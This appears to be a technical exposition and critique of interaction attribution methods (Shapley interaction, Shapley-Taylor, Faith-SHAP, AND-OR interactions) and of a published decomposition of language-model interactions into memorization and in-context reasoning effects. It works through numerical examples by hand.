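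Fujimoto and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with a condition that is easier to interpret. They call a group of features a partnership if its members have no effect until all of them are visible. Such a group behaves like one feature, so its interaction score should equal the score it would get if merged into one. They prove that this condition is equivalent to the recursive axiom, given linearity, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom for partnerships.

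The merging condition also shows why the index breaks efficiency. In the game 4·u_{123}, features 1 and 2 form a partnership. Merging them splits the 4 equally between the merged feature and feature 3, so the pair 12 gets 2. The pairs 13 and 23 are also partnerships, so each of them gets 2 as well. The pairs' values add up to 6 and the single features' values to 4, but the total effect is only 4.

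The excess grows with the size of the interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate that if the score is 1 when all n features are visible and 0 otherwise, the pair scores sum to n/2. They mention a correction that subtracts half the sum of a feature's pair scores from its Shapley value. In our example, the single features then get 0.33, 1.33 and −0.67, and the total is 9 again. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists the general version of this correction as n-Shapley values.

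Fujimoto and colleagues show that replacing the condition on partnerships, with their other axioms unchanged, selects the chaining interaction index. The new condition is that a partnership's score must be a fixed multiple of any one member's score, where the multiple depends only on the partnership's size. This index gives the pair 12 a score of 4.67 instead of 4. Both conditions sound reasonable, and it is hard to justify preferring one without already assuming something about which scores are right.

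### The Shapley-Taylor index and interaction distribution

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and replace the recursive axiom with one they call interaction distribution. If a game consists of a single interaction among the features in T, every smaller group inside T must receive zero, unless it has the maximum size that the index scores. An interaction among more features than that maximum therefore goes entirely to groups of the maximum size.

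The uniqueness proof follows Shapley's closely. It starts with the game c·u_T and a maximum interaction order k. Groups with a member outside T get 0 by the dummy axiom. Proper subsets of T with fewer than k features get 0 by the new axiom. If T has fewer than k features, T is the only group left, and efficiency gives it the full c. Otherwise, only the groups of k features inside T are left. Their scores are equal by symmetry and sum to c by efficiency, so each gets c divided by "|T| choose k". Linearity extends the result to all games.

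In the example, the single features get 1, 2 and 0, the amount each adds by itself. The third-order interaction adds 4/3 to each pair's score, so the pairs get 3.33, 1.33 and 1.33. All six scores sum to 9.

Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index differ in how they order features for unmasking. For Shapley-Taylor, we unmask the three features in a random order and record how strongly features 1 and 2 interact given whatever came before both of them. Feature 3 comes before both in a third of the orders, so the score is 2·(2/3) + 6·(1/3) = 3.33. For the Shapley interaction index, we first tie features 1 and 2 together as one item. Feature 3 then comes first half of the time, so the score is 4. Gevaert and Saeys note that Shapley-Taylor can favour some orders over others without losing efficiency, much as asymmetric Shapley values do. It is unclear whether every efficient index that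 follows a closely related distribution axiom has this form.

Under interaction distribution, scores below the top order leave out everything that happens when other features are visible, while scores at the top order mix effects that involve different numbers of features. For example, the pair 12 scores 3.33 when the top order is two, but 2 when it is three. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this mixing and note that a higher top order reduces it but makes the explanation longer.

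Tsai and colleagues constructed an example in which this drawback is severe. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.2 units through poor cooperation, so the full team produces 11 − 0.2·55 = 0. A person working alone also produces nothing, so the Shapley-Taylor index gives every person 0. Efficiency and symmetry then force every pair's value to 0 as well, even though a team of five would produce 3 units.

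### Faith-SHAP and the best fit

Tsai and colleagues start from another property of the Shapley value. If we try to predict every masked score by adding up one number per visible feature, the Shapley values minimize a certain weighted sum of squared errors. They extend this to groups, choosing the scores E(S) that minimize

The weighted squared error is Σ μ(T)·(v(T) − Σ E(S))², where the outer sum runs over all sets T and the inner sum runs over groups S ⊆ T whose size is at most the top order.

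The weights μ(T) set how much an error on each masked input counts. An index that minimizes the weighted sum of these errors is called a faithful interaction index, and every such index satisfies linearity. Efficiency holds exactly when μ is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces a perfect fit there. Symmetry holds exactly when μ depends only on the size of T. Adding the dummy axiom leaves one set of weights and so one index, Faith-SHAP. Replacing efficiency with a merging axiom like the one for the Banzhaf value makes the weights uniform and gives Faith-Banzhaf.

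With ten features, Faith-SHAP weights an error 70 times as heavily when one or nine features are visible as when five are. With three features, all the finite weights are equal, so we can check the fit by hand. Faith-SHAP gives the single features 0.33, 1.33 and −0.67, and the pairs 4, 2 and 2.

| Visible features | v | Sum of Shapley-Taylor scores | Sum of Faith-SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
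| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 6.33 | 5.67 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Shapley-Taylor matches the model's score exactly when one feature is present, but overshoots it by 1.33 when two are present. Faith-SHAP misses each of the six partly masked scores by 0.67, which halves the sum of squared errors from 5.33 to 2.67. On the eleven-person task with p = 0.2, Faith-SHAP gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the task description.

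The theorem proves uniqueness only among faithful indices. Shapley-Taylor satisfies the same four axioms but is not faithful, so the axioms alone do not determine a single index. Uniqueness also depends on requiring a best fit, just as it depends on the recursive axiom and interaction distribution for the other indices. The best-fit requirement is easier to motivate, but it still involves a choice, because one could reasonably minimize many different squared errors.

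### The trade-off on the example

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 3.33 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 9 |
| Faith-SHAP | 0.33 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The Shapley interaction index assigns effects that sum to 17, although the output is only 9. Shapley-Taylor effects have the right total, but the method assigns the entire third-order effect to the pairs. Faith-SHAP gives feature 3 a negative effect, although unmasking feature 3 never lowers the output. This violates the monotonicity axiom of Fujimoto and colleagues, under which no single feature may get a negative effect in a game where unmasking never lowers the output.

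The negative score follows from the general formula of Tsai and colleagues, which divides the effect of an interaction among t features, with t at least two. Each pair of those features gets 6/(t(t+1)) of the effect, and each individual feature gets −2(t−2)/(t(t+1)). Every positive interaction among more than two features therefore lowers the individual scores of those features, which offsets pair scores that add up to more than the interaction's effect.

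The corrected Shapley interaction scores from earlier match Faith-SHAP's here. The methods first differ when four features interact, where Faith-SHAP gives each pair 0.3 of the effect and the Shapley interaction index gives it 0.33.

The methods still give each feature the same total. If we add half of a feature's pair scores to its individual score, Shapley-Taylor gives feature 3 a total of 0 + (1.33 + 1.33)/2 = 1.33, and Faith-SHAP gives it −0.67 + (2 + 2)/2 = 1.33. Both equal the Shapley value. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this property hierarchical efficiency and prove it for Shapley-based interactions in general. For the uncorrected Shapley interaction index, the individual scores are already the totals. The methods therefore differ in how much of a feature's Shapley value they assign to the feature alone and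 how much to its interactions.

The methods disagree about a majority vote among three features, where the score is 1 if at least two features are visible and 0 otherwise. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each feature and 0.33 to each pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this correct, since no feature raises the score alone, and they criticize the Shapley interaction index for giving every pair 0. Faith-SHAP also gives every pair 0, and each feature 0.33, because a straight line is the best fit to the scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 for zero to three visible features. Shapley-Taylor is the better choice for learning what a feature does by itself, but there is more reason to use Faith-SHAP for predicting how the score changes under masking.

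Shapley's axioms can be translated from features to groups of features in more than one way. *Joint Shapley values* (2021) uses a different translation, based on a process in which several features can arrive at once, and proves that exactly one measure satisfies its versions of the axioms.

### What a single number per pair leaves out

The majority vote also shows a limitation that none of these indices can avoid. The interaction between features 1 and 2 is +1 when feature 3 is masked, because a majority then requires both, and −1 when feature 3 is visible, because either one is then enough. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to 0, the same score that two unrelated features would get.

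In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that a single signed score per pair mixes what a feature contributes uniquely, what it duplicates, and what it contributes only in combination. They propose a separate number for each, based on how much the feature improves the prediction in every possible context. Uniqueness is the smallest of these improvements. Redundancy is the improvement from the feature alone minus the smallest improvement. Synergy is the largest improvement minus the improvement from the feature alone.

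By the same definitions, feature 3 in the three-feature example has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 4, because it adds 0, 0, 0 or 4 to the score. Feature 1 adds between 1 and 7, and it adds 1 alone, so it has a uniqueness of 1, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 6. In a model whose score is 1 if either of two features is visible, each feature has a redundancy of 1, and its uniqueness and synergy are 0.

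Their theorem concerns three random bits and a model that computes whether the number of ones is odd. Knowing any two bits doesn't help predict the output, so the only effect is a third-order interaction of size 1/2, measured by squared error. Aghilar and colleagues report that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP give every pair 0, while the Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of size 1/4. Their own method gives each bit a synergy of 1/2. The zeros are correct when the top order is three, but when it is two, the published formulas give each pair 1/6 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/4 for Faith-SHAP. These indices then also spread the effect over pairs that have no effect of their own.

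Aghilar and colleagues state that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result, and its scope is narrower than their title suggests. The failure comes from leaving out interactions among more than two features. The full list of AND interactions still uses one number per group and represents this model exactly, with a single nonzero interaction for the three bits. Their three numbers per feature have weaknesses too, since they don't add up to the output and they depend on extreme contexts, which sampling may miss. For an image with 196 patches, the estimated uniqueness is only an upper bound.

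Pair scores also don't distinguish feature j's effect on feature i from i's effect on j. Baniecki and colleagues measure how much j changes the attribution of i. They treat that attribution as a new value function, with i always visible, and compute the Shapley value of j in it. If the attributions are Shapley values, feature 1 accounts for 0.67 of feature 3's score in the example, and feature 3 accounts for 0.67 of feature 1's. With Shapley values, the two directions are always equal and add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor score, here 1.33.

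The two directions can differ when a gradient-based method produces the attributions. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives a third of the interaction term to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, so the effect of x₂ on the attribution of x₁ is half as large as the reverse effect. When x₂ = 1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ has the same masked scores, but its two directions are equal. The direction therefore reflects how the attribution method treats partly visible inputs and is not evidence that one word acts on another.

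### AND-OR interactions and the sparsity criterion

All the indices so far are built from AND interactions, which awkwardly describe features that can replace each other. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective is enough to make the sentiment negative, and the effect disappears only when we mask both. Li and Zhang describe this with an OR interaction between the two words.

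Li and Zhang prove that OR interactions alone can also rebuild every masked score, and in only one way. For a nonempty set S, the formula is

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), summed over T ⊆ S,

where N∖T means that everything except T is visible. It is the formula for AND interactions with the roles of masked and visible exchanged, apart from the sign.

The function v = (1 or 2) is 1 if either feature is visible and 0 otherwise. It needs three AND effects: 1 for feature 1, 1 for feature 2, and −1 for the pair, which corrects the double counting when both are visible. It needs only one OR effect, of size 1. The function v = (1 and 2) needs one AND effect and three OR effects.

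Since a network may contain both patterns, Li and Zhang divide the score into two parts, v = v_and + v_or. They explain the first part with AND interactions and the second with OR interactions. For each set T, a free parameter γ(T) determines the division:

v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + γ(T) and v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − γ(T).

The effects reproduce every masked score exactly for any values of the 2ⁿ parameters γ. The argument that made AND interactions unique therefore no longer applies, and we need another criterion to choose γ. Li and Zhang choose the γ that minimizes the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all effects, which tends to leave few nonzero effects.

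| Explanation of v = (1 or 2) | AND effects | OR effects | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 1, 1, −1 | none | 3 |
| Equal division, γ = 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| OR only | none | 1 | 1 |

No explanation can have a smaller sum of absolute effects than the last row. Since v(∅) = 0, the effects must sum to the full score of 1, so their absolute sizes must sum to at least 1.

However, the sparsity criterion doesn't always select a single explanation. Suppose two words each add 1 to the score, independently of each other. Two single-word effects of 1 explain this exactly. An AND effect of 1 plus an OR effect of 1 for the pair also explains it exactly, because one visible word triggers only the OR effect and two trigger both. Both explanations have two effects and an L1 norm of 2, so the criterion doesn't determine whether the words interact.

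The running example has the same problem. Its four AND effects, 1, 2, 2 and 4, have an L1 norm of 9. We can also explain it with an effect of 1 for feature 2, an AND effect of 3 and an OR effect of 1 for features 1 and 2 together, and the third-order effect of 4. These four effects also have an L1 norm of 9, but feature 1 has no effect of its own.

Minimizing the L1 norm also breaks linearity, which AND interactions satisfy. For example, suppose one model scores 1 when feature 1 or feature 2 (or both) is visible, a second scores −1 when feature 1 is visible, and a third scores −1 when feature 2 is visible. The sparsest explanation of each model is a single effect. The sum of the models is −1 when both features are visible and 0 otherwise, so its sparsest explanation is one AND effect of −1. Adding the three separate explanations instead gives three effects.

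Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, found that the ambiguity is large in practice. They explained one sentence twice with the same language model, BERT, changing only the starting values of γ, and the two lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%. They attribute the difference to local minima with similar losses, but the L1 norm is convex in γ, so every local minimum is global. The two runs must have either reached ties like those above or stopped before reaching a minimum. Better optimization would help only in the second case.

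Exact matching is also less useful when the masked scores contain noise. Chen and colleagues show that if these scores have independent errors with variance σ², an interaction of order m has an error with variance 2^m·σ², which is 1,024σ² for ten features. Li and Zhang therefore allow deviations from the masked scores of up to 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)|, and Chen and colleagues allow up to 2%. This makes the explanation shorter, but the effects no longer reproduce the scores exactly.

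To reduce the ambiguity, Chen and colleagues jointly explain several models trained for the same task. For each possible interaction, the main penalty counts only the strongest effect across the models, so an interaction that one model already has adds little to the penalty when it appears in the others. They tested this on pairs of models for sentiment, next-word prediction and digit recognition. The models in each pair shared more interactions with this method than under the ordinary L1 criterion, and they shared low-order interactions more often than high-order ones.

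The increase in sharing is weak evidence that the interactions are real, because the new penalty rewards sharing directly. The method may help find patterns that any good model of a task would learn, but someone looking for a fault in one particular model is more likely to want the interactions that other models don't have.

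## Condition dependence and variable independence, and what they determine

An interaction index can show that the words "Emily" and "plays" together push a language model towards "piano" as its next word, but not where that effect comes from. The model may have learned to associate the two words during training, or it may be using an earlier sentence in the prompt, such as "Peter is a pianist". Lou and colleagues proposed condition dependence and variable independence to split every interaction into the parts that come from each of these sources.

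### Premises, questions and equivalent prompts

In their system, a prompt x consists of a premise followed by a question q. For example, the premise "Caren works as a teacher" is followed by the question "Emily is the colleague of Caren. Emily works as a". The score is the log-odds of the correct next word, here "teacher". The features are ten words of the question, and the premise stays visible.

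We write v(T|x) for the score when the premise and the question words in T are visible, and I(S|x) for the interactions computed from these scores. Running the model on the question without its premise gives v(T|q) and I(S|q).

A model's score also changes with details that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the teacher. Lou and colleagues therefore write a set E of ten prompts that they call logically equivalent. It contains the original prompt and nine variants:

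| Change | Variants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant background | 2 | The premise adds that Caren likes singing |
| Paraphrase | 2 | "The school hired Caren as a teacher" |
| Renaming | 5 | "Caren" becomes "Tina" in the premise and the question |

Every variant uses the same ten question words as features, with a new name replacing the old one. Averaging the scores over E gives v(T|E), and the interactions of these averages are I(S|E).

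### The two axioms

The aim is to write each interaction as a sum of three parts:

I(S|x) = F(S|x) + R(S|x) + C(S|x).

F is the foundational memorization effect, which is already present when the model's input is the question alone. R is the in-context reasoning effect, which the premise adds or changes. C is the chaotic memorization effect, which varies with logically irrelevant details.

- Condition dependence: if x = q, then R(S|x) = 0 for every set S.
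- Variable independence: for every prompt x in E, v(N|x) − v(N|E) = Σ C(S|x), summed over all nonempty sets S. In addition, F(S|x) and R(S|x) are the same for all prompts in E.

The reason for condition dependence is that without a premise, the context contains nothing to reason from. Variable independence reflects the idea that Caren's singing has no bearing on Emily's job, so any effect the singing has on the score can't be due to reasoning.

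### The published formulas

Lou and colleagues use these formulas for the three parts:

F(S|x) = I(S|q)

R(S|x) = I(S|E) − I(S|q)

C(S|x) = I(S|x) − I(S|E)

Suppose a pair of words has an interaction of 2.0 in the original prompt, 1.5 in the average over equivalent prompts and 0.9 in the bare question. The foundational effect is then 0.9, the reasoning effect is 0.6 and the chaotic effect is 0.5.

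The three parts always add up to I(S|x), because I(S|q) and I(S|E) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Since the interactions rebuild every masked score, so do the three parts together. Lou and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the decomposition is faithful to the model. However, the parts would still add up to I(S|x) if we replaced I(S|q) and I(S|E) with two random numbers, so the correct total gives no reason to think that 0.9 of it comes from memory.

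The names of the parts also suggest more than the formulas measure. One of the bare questions is "James is the son of John. Mary is the mother of", and a model could guess "James" just because the text mentions him. The formulas would count this guess as foundational memorization. If a model wrote "teacher" only because that word had just appeared in the premise, the formulas would count that as reasoning.

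The derivations below use AND interactions, for which I(S|E) is the average of I(S|x) over the prompts in E. Lou and colleagues apply the formulas to AND and OR interactions separately, after searching for the sparsest explanation. Because that search breaks linearity, I(S|E) need not be the average of I(S|x), and part of a "chaotic" effect may come from the search. The uniqueness results below apply to that case only if a fixed linear rule divides the score between AND and OR.

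### Enhanced, eliminated and reversed patterns

Lou and colleagues also classify interactions by how the reasoning effect R compares with the total memorization effect, M = F + C.

| Pattern | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced | M and R have the same sign | M = 1.4, R = 0.6, total 2.0 |
| Eliminated | Opposite signs, and M is at least as large in size as R | M = 1.4, R = −0.6, total 0.8 |
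| Reversed | Opposite signs, and R is larger in size than M | M = 1.4, R = −2.0, total −0.6 |

The name "eliminated" is misleading because the class includes reductions of any size. An interaction that falls from 1.4 to 1.3 is in the same class as one that falls to 0. An interaction that the premise creates from nothing (M = 0) belongs to none of the three classes, although Lou and colleagues write that the classes cover every interaction.

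A more serious problem is that M includes the chaotic effect, so equivalent prompts can fall into different classes even though they have the same R by definition. In the example with an average interaction of 1.5, the original prompt has M = 1.4 and R = 0.6, so its pattern is enhanced. If another prompt in E has an interaction of 0.3, its chaotic effect is −1.2. That gives M = −0.3 and R = 0.6, so its pattern is reversed. Comparing R with F alone would give every prompt in E the same class.

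### What variable independence determines

Lou and colleagues derive their formulas from the axioms informally, without proving that no other formulas satisfy the axioms. We can test whether any others do using only the definitions.

Variable independence makes F and R the same for all prompts in E, so their sum is also the same. Call this sum G(S). The chaotic effect must then be I(S|x) − G(S), and the question is whether the axiom determines G(S). Its equation concerns only the total over all sets S, which leaves a lot of freedom. Take two equivalent prompts, x and x′, with two question words and a fully masked score of 0:

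| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Both words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions in x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Interactions in x′ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Average, I(S\|E) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Published chaotic effects in x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Published chaotic effects in x′ | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Alternative chaotic effects in x | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Alternative chaotic effects in x′ | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The published and alternative effects both have the totals that the axiom requires, and both leave the same G(S) in the two prompts. But the alternative assigns word 1 a chaotic effect of 2, even though its interaction doesn't change between the prompts at all. In general, the axiom permits

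C(S|x) = I(S|x) − I(S|E) − c(S),

where the constants c(S) are the same for all prompts in E and sum to zero.

To remove this freedom, we can require the equation to hold for every masked version of the prompt as well as for the full one:

v(T|x) − v(T|E) = Σ C(S|x), summed over S ⊆ T, for every set T.

These equations have the same form as those that define AND interactions, so their only solution is the published formula for C. Lou and colleagues seem to intend this version, since they average the scores of every masked prompt, but their axiom mentions only the full prompt. Requiring the chaotic effects of each set S to average to zero over E would also be enough.

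The stronger requirement is harder to justify than the original. Suppose one premise is only that Caren is a teacher, and an equivalent premise adds that Tom is a doctor. Tom is irrelevant as long as the question refers to Caren's colleague. Once we mask the name "Caren", Emily could be a colleague of either, and a model that reasons perfectly should become less confident in "teacher".

For example, suppose "Caren" is the only feature and the log-odds of "teacher" are 4 in both full prompts. Masking the name leaves them at 4 when the premise mentions only Caren and reduces them to 0 when it also mentions Tom. The interaction for "Caren" is therefore 0 in the first prompt and 4 in the second, averaging 2. The published formula gives chaotic effects of −2 and 2, although the model has ignored Tom exactly when it should.

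This example also breaks the original equation. The two full prompts have equal scores, so v(N|x) − v(N|E) is 0, but the chaotic effect is −2 or 2. The difference comes from the fully masked scores, which are 4 and 0. The interactions of nonempty sets sum to v(N|x) − v(∅|x), and so

Σ C(S|x) = [v(N|x) − v(N|E)] − [v(∅|x) − v(∅|E)].

The published formulas thus satisfy the equation for all prompts in E only if every prompt has the same fully masked score. No other formulas would avoid this condition, because the equation requires the sum of G(S) to equal v(N|E) − v(∅|x), and G(S) can't depend on x. Equal fully masked scores are unlikely, because masking the question leaves the premise visible, and equivalent prompts usually differ in their premises.

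The simplest fix is to treat v(∅|x) as the interaction of the empty set and divide it into three parts as well. In the prompt without Tom, the empty set then has a chaotic effect of 4 − 2 = 2, which offsets the −2 for "Caren". The rest of the analysis includes the empty set this way unless stated otherwise.

### What condition dependence determines

With the stronger version of variable independence, foundational and reasoning effects must add up to I(S|E), which is 1.5 in the first numerical example. Condition dependence doesn't determine how to divide this amount, because it applies only to the bare question. All of the following splits satisfy both axioms, provided that each one assigns the bare question a foundational effect of 0.9 and nothing else:

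| Split of the full prompt | Foundational | Reasoning | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formulas | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| No reasoning | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No foundational memorization | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

One could therefore satisfy the axioms by declaring that no model ever reasons from a premise. To exclude such splits, we need another assumption, that adding the premise leaves the foundational effects unchanged:

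F(S|x) = F(S|q).

If the bare question has no chaotic effects, its entire interaction is foundational, so F(S|x) must equal I(S|q). The reasoning effect is the remainder, I(S|E) − I(S|q), so the published formulas are the only ones possible. But this proof depends on the stronger version of variable independence and on two assumptions that appear in neither axiom.

Lou and colleagues implicitly make the assumption about the premise when they describe reasoning effects as the changes that adding a premise makes. The assumption is doubtful as a claim about how models work. A premise about a pianist could lead a model to recall facts about music that it would not have used for the question alone. The formulas would count the effect of those facts as reasoning, although the model learned them in training.

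*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) instead measures both contributions while the premise is present, in models that answer a question and then explain the answer. At each step of the explanation, it estimates how much the model draws on knowledge from training and how much on the context, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference ranges from −1, when the context dominates, to 1, when knowledge from training does. This avoids assuming that knowledge from training contributes the same amount with and without a premise, but the results depend on being able to separate the two contributions inside the model.

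### Whether the formulas satisfy the axioms

The published formulas satisfy condition dependence if the bare question is equivalent only to itself. Then I(S|E) equals I(S|q) when x = q, and the reasoning effect is 0.

However, renaming usually changes the question as well as the premise. If prompts about Caren and Tina are equivalent, it is hard to see why the bare questions about Caren and Tina would not be. Let E_q be the set of questions that we get by removing the premise from each prompt in E. Applied to the bare question, the published formula for reasoning gives

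R(S|q) = I(S|E_q) − I(S|q),

which need not be 0. If the interaction is 0.9 in the original question and 0.7 on average over E_q, the reasoning effect of a prompt with no premise is −0.2.

The formulas also conflict with variable independence, which requires equivalent prompts to have the same foundational effect. If we compare each prompt with its own question, the foundational effect is the interaction in that question, and that interaction can vary with the name. We could instead use the original question for every prompt, but the results would depend on which name the researcher wrote first.

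Both problems disappear if we replace I(S|q) with its average over equivalent questions:

F(S|x) = I(S|E_q)

R(S|x) = I(S|E) − I(S|E_q)

C(S|x) = I(S|x) − I(S|E)

For a bare question, E_q also replaces E in the last two lines, so the reasoning effect is exactly 0. The next table compares the two versions when E contains only the prompts about Caren and Tina. Each split lists the foundational, reasoning and chaotic effects in that order.

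| Prompt | Interaction | Published split | Repaired split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caren, with premise | 2.0 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 |
| Tina, with premise | 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0, −0.5 | 0.7, 0.8, −0.5 |
| Caren, question only | 0.9 | 0.9, −0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0, 0.2 |
| Tina, question only | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.7, 0, −0.2 |

The repair also strengthens the uniqueness result by removing the assumption that bare questions have no chaotic effects. Variable independence, applied to E_q, now determines those effects. By condition dependence, the rest of the bare question's interaction is foundational. We assume the premise leaves foundational effects unchanged, so the full prompt has the same foundational effect. The published formulas are the special case in which E_q contains only q.

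The difference can change how we describe an interaction. Suppose that I(S|x) and I(S|E) are both 0.8, I(S|q) is 0.9, and I(S|E_q) is 0.7. The pattern counts as eliminated under the published reasoning effect, which is −0.1, but as enhanced under the repaired effect, which is 0.1.

The averages over E and E_q should use matching weights. In the sets of ten prompts, the original prompt, the two with added background and the two paraphrases usually share one question, while the five renamed prompts each have their own. The original question should therefore get half the weight in E_q, not a sixth. R is then the average difference between each prompt and its own question, so a name that raises the interaction equally with and without the premise does not affect R.

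Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) set a precedent for averaging explanations in this way in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. They considered networks whose predictions stay the same under certain changes to the input, such as shifting a recorded heartbeat in time, and proved that averaging any explanation over all of these changes makes it stay the same too. They recommend averaging only when the model itself is invariant, and a language model generally isn't invariant under renaming. This restriction matters less here, because the repaired formulas record the differences between names as chaotic effects instead of discarding them.

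Crabbé and van der Schaar also found that some methods need a baseline that the changes don't affect. Prompts with different premises violate a similar condition because their fully masked versions are different texts. In other experiments, a network's predictions were almost invariant, but its feature importance scores were not.

Similarly, with variable independence, the chaotic effects of two equivalent prompts have the same total if the prompts have the same score, but the individual effects can still be large and cancel out. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared individual interactions under pairs of equivalent prompt templates and found that most of the strong ones changed substantially even when the model's answer did not.

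### Deciding which prompts are equivalent

Lou and colleagues call prompts equivalent if the same reasoning should lead to the answer. This is looser than logical equivalence, which requires two statements to imply each other. Few of the prompts in E are logically equivalent, since a premise about Caren implies nothing about Tina, and no statement about Caren's job implies that she likes singing.

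Their examples show that this is hard to judge. In one prompt, Julia is having a birthday party, Anna is leaving work early, and the model has to predict whom Anna plans to visit. A variant adds that Julia invited Anna and that they are good friends. These additions are supposed to be irrelevant background, but they are clearly evidence that Anna will visit Julia. A model that becomes more confident has used the premise well, yet the formulas treat the difference between the prompts as chaotic memorization.

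Other researchers draw the line elsewhere:

- *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) requires each question to imply the other and rejects a rewritten question if it adds irrelevant information. This excludes the added background that Lou and colleagues allow.
- *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asks a language model whether two questions have the same intent, carry the same assumptions and could replace each other in context. Renaming would probably fail this test.
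- *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measures how much a context changes a model's answers. It averages over people, places and other entities for some purposes, but it also gives each entity a score for how easily contexts change the answers about it. Differences between names are a result to explain in this work, and not noise.

Equivalence can also be a matter of degree. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether pairs of reworded prompts asked for the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The axioms cannot represent such a rating, since a prompt is either in E or not.

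Changing E moves effects between categories. In the next example, the model and the prompt about Caren stay the same while E grows. The third prompt, about Kate, has an interaction of 0.6 when its premise is included and 0.7 when it is not. The splits use the repaired formulas.

| Prompts in E | Foundational | Reasoning | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caren | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Caren, Tina | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
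| Caren, Tina, Kate | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With only one prompt in E, chaotic effects are 0 by definition, however erratic the model is. Adding prompts lowers the reasoning effect if their interactions are weaker, and would raise it if their interactions are stronger. The shares of reasoning and chaotic memorization that Lou and colleagues measured therefore apply to the prompts they wrote, and different paraphrases could have given different shares for the same models.

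### Why joint effects count as reasoning

Some effects require both the premise and the question, and the formulas assign these entirely to reasoning. Suppose that the log-odds of "piano" are as follows, and that E contains only one prompt:

| | Premise absent | Premise present |
|---|---|---|
| Question masked | −4 | −1 |
| Question visible | −2 | 3 |

The question alone raises the score by 2, and the premise alone raises it by 3. Together they raise it by 7, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate effects. This joint effect of 2 is the AND interaction between the premise and the question if we treat each as one feature.

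The foundational effects of all nonempty sets sum to −2 − (−4) = 2. The reasoning effects sum to (3 + 1) − (−2 + 4) = 2, which equals the joint effect. Neither sum includes the 3 that the premise adds by itself, because it only changes the fully masked score, which the published system leaves as a constant. This is hard to reconcile with the starting point of Lou and colleagues, who attribute the entire difference of 5 between the scores with and without the premise to reasoning. Including the empty set, whose reasoning effect is 3, brings their total to 5, as intended.

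Crediting the premise with 5 amounts to showing the question first and adding the premise last. The opposite order gives a different answer, and the Shapley value takes the average:

| Order | Question | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Question first | 2 | 5 |
| Premise first | 4 | 3 |
| Average of both orders | 3 | 4 |

Putting the question first is thus an asymmetric Shapley value. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) introduced these rules to machine learning and described them as the only ones that satisfy Shapley's axioms other than symmetry. But those axioms also allow a rule that gives the premise 150% of every joint effect and the question −50%, so monotonicity is needed to rule out such negative shares. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes that axiom.

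With two features, adding monotonicity leaves only the premise's share of the joint effect undetermined. This share can be any number from 0 to 1. Symmetry would set it to 1/2, and the formulas of Lou and colleagues set it to 1.

The order of the features can matter a great deal on real data. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value, but it received the largest attribution when they placed age, sex, native country and race before the other features. They chose that order because these four features can influence education or marital status, but not the other way round.

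It is less clear what would justify an order for premises and questions. A model acquires its memory before it reads any prompt, which is a reason to count the question's effect first, but the premise comes before the question in the prompt. Without the premise, the score would fall by 5, so the published order is right if we want to know the effect of removing it. But we have no reason in this example to prefer 5 over 3 or 4 when dividing credit for the answer. Lee and colleagues regard such weightings as the evaluator's preference, since there is usually no further task that could show which is correct. They recommend reporting how the results change across a range of weights, which here would mean reporting that the premise's credit lies between 3 and 5.

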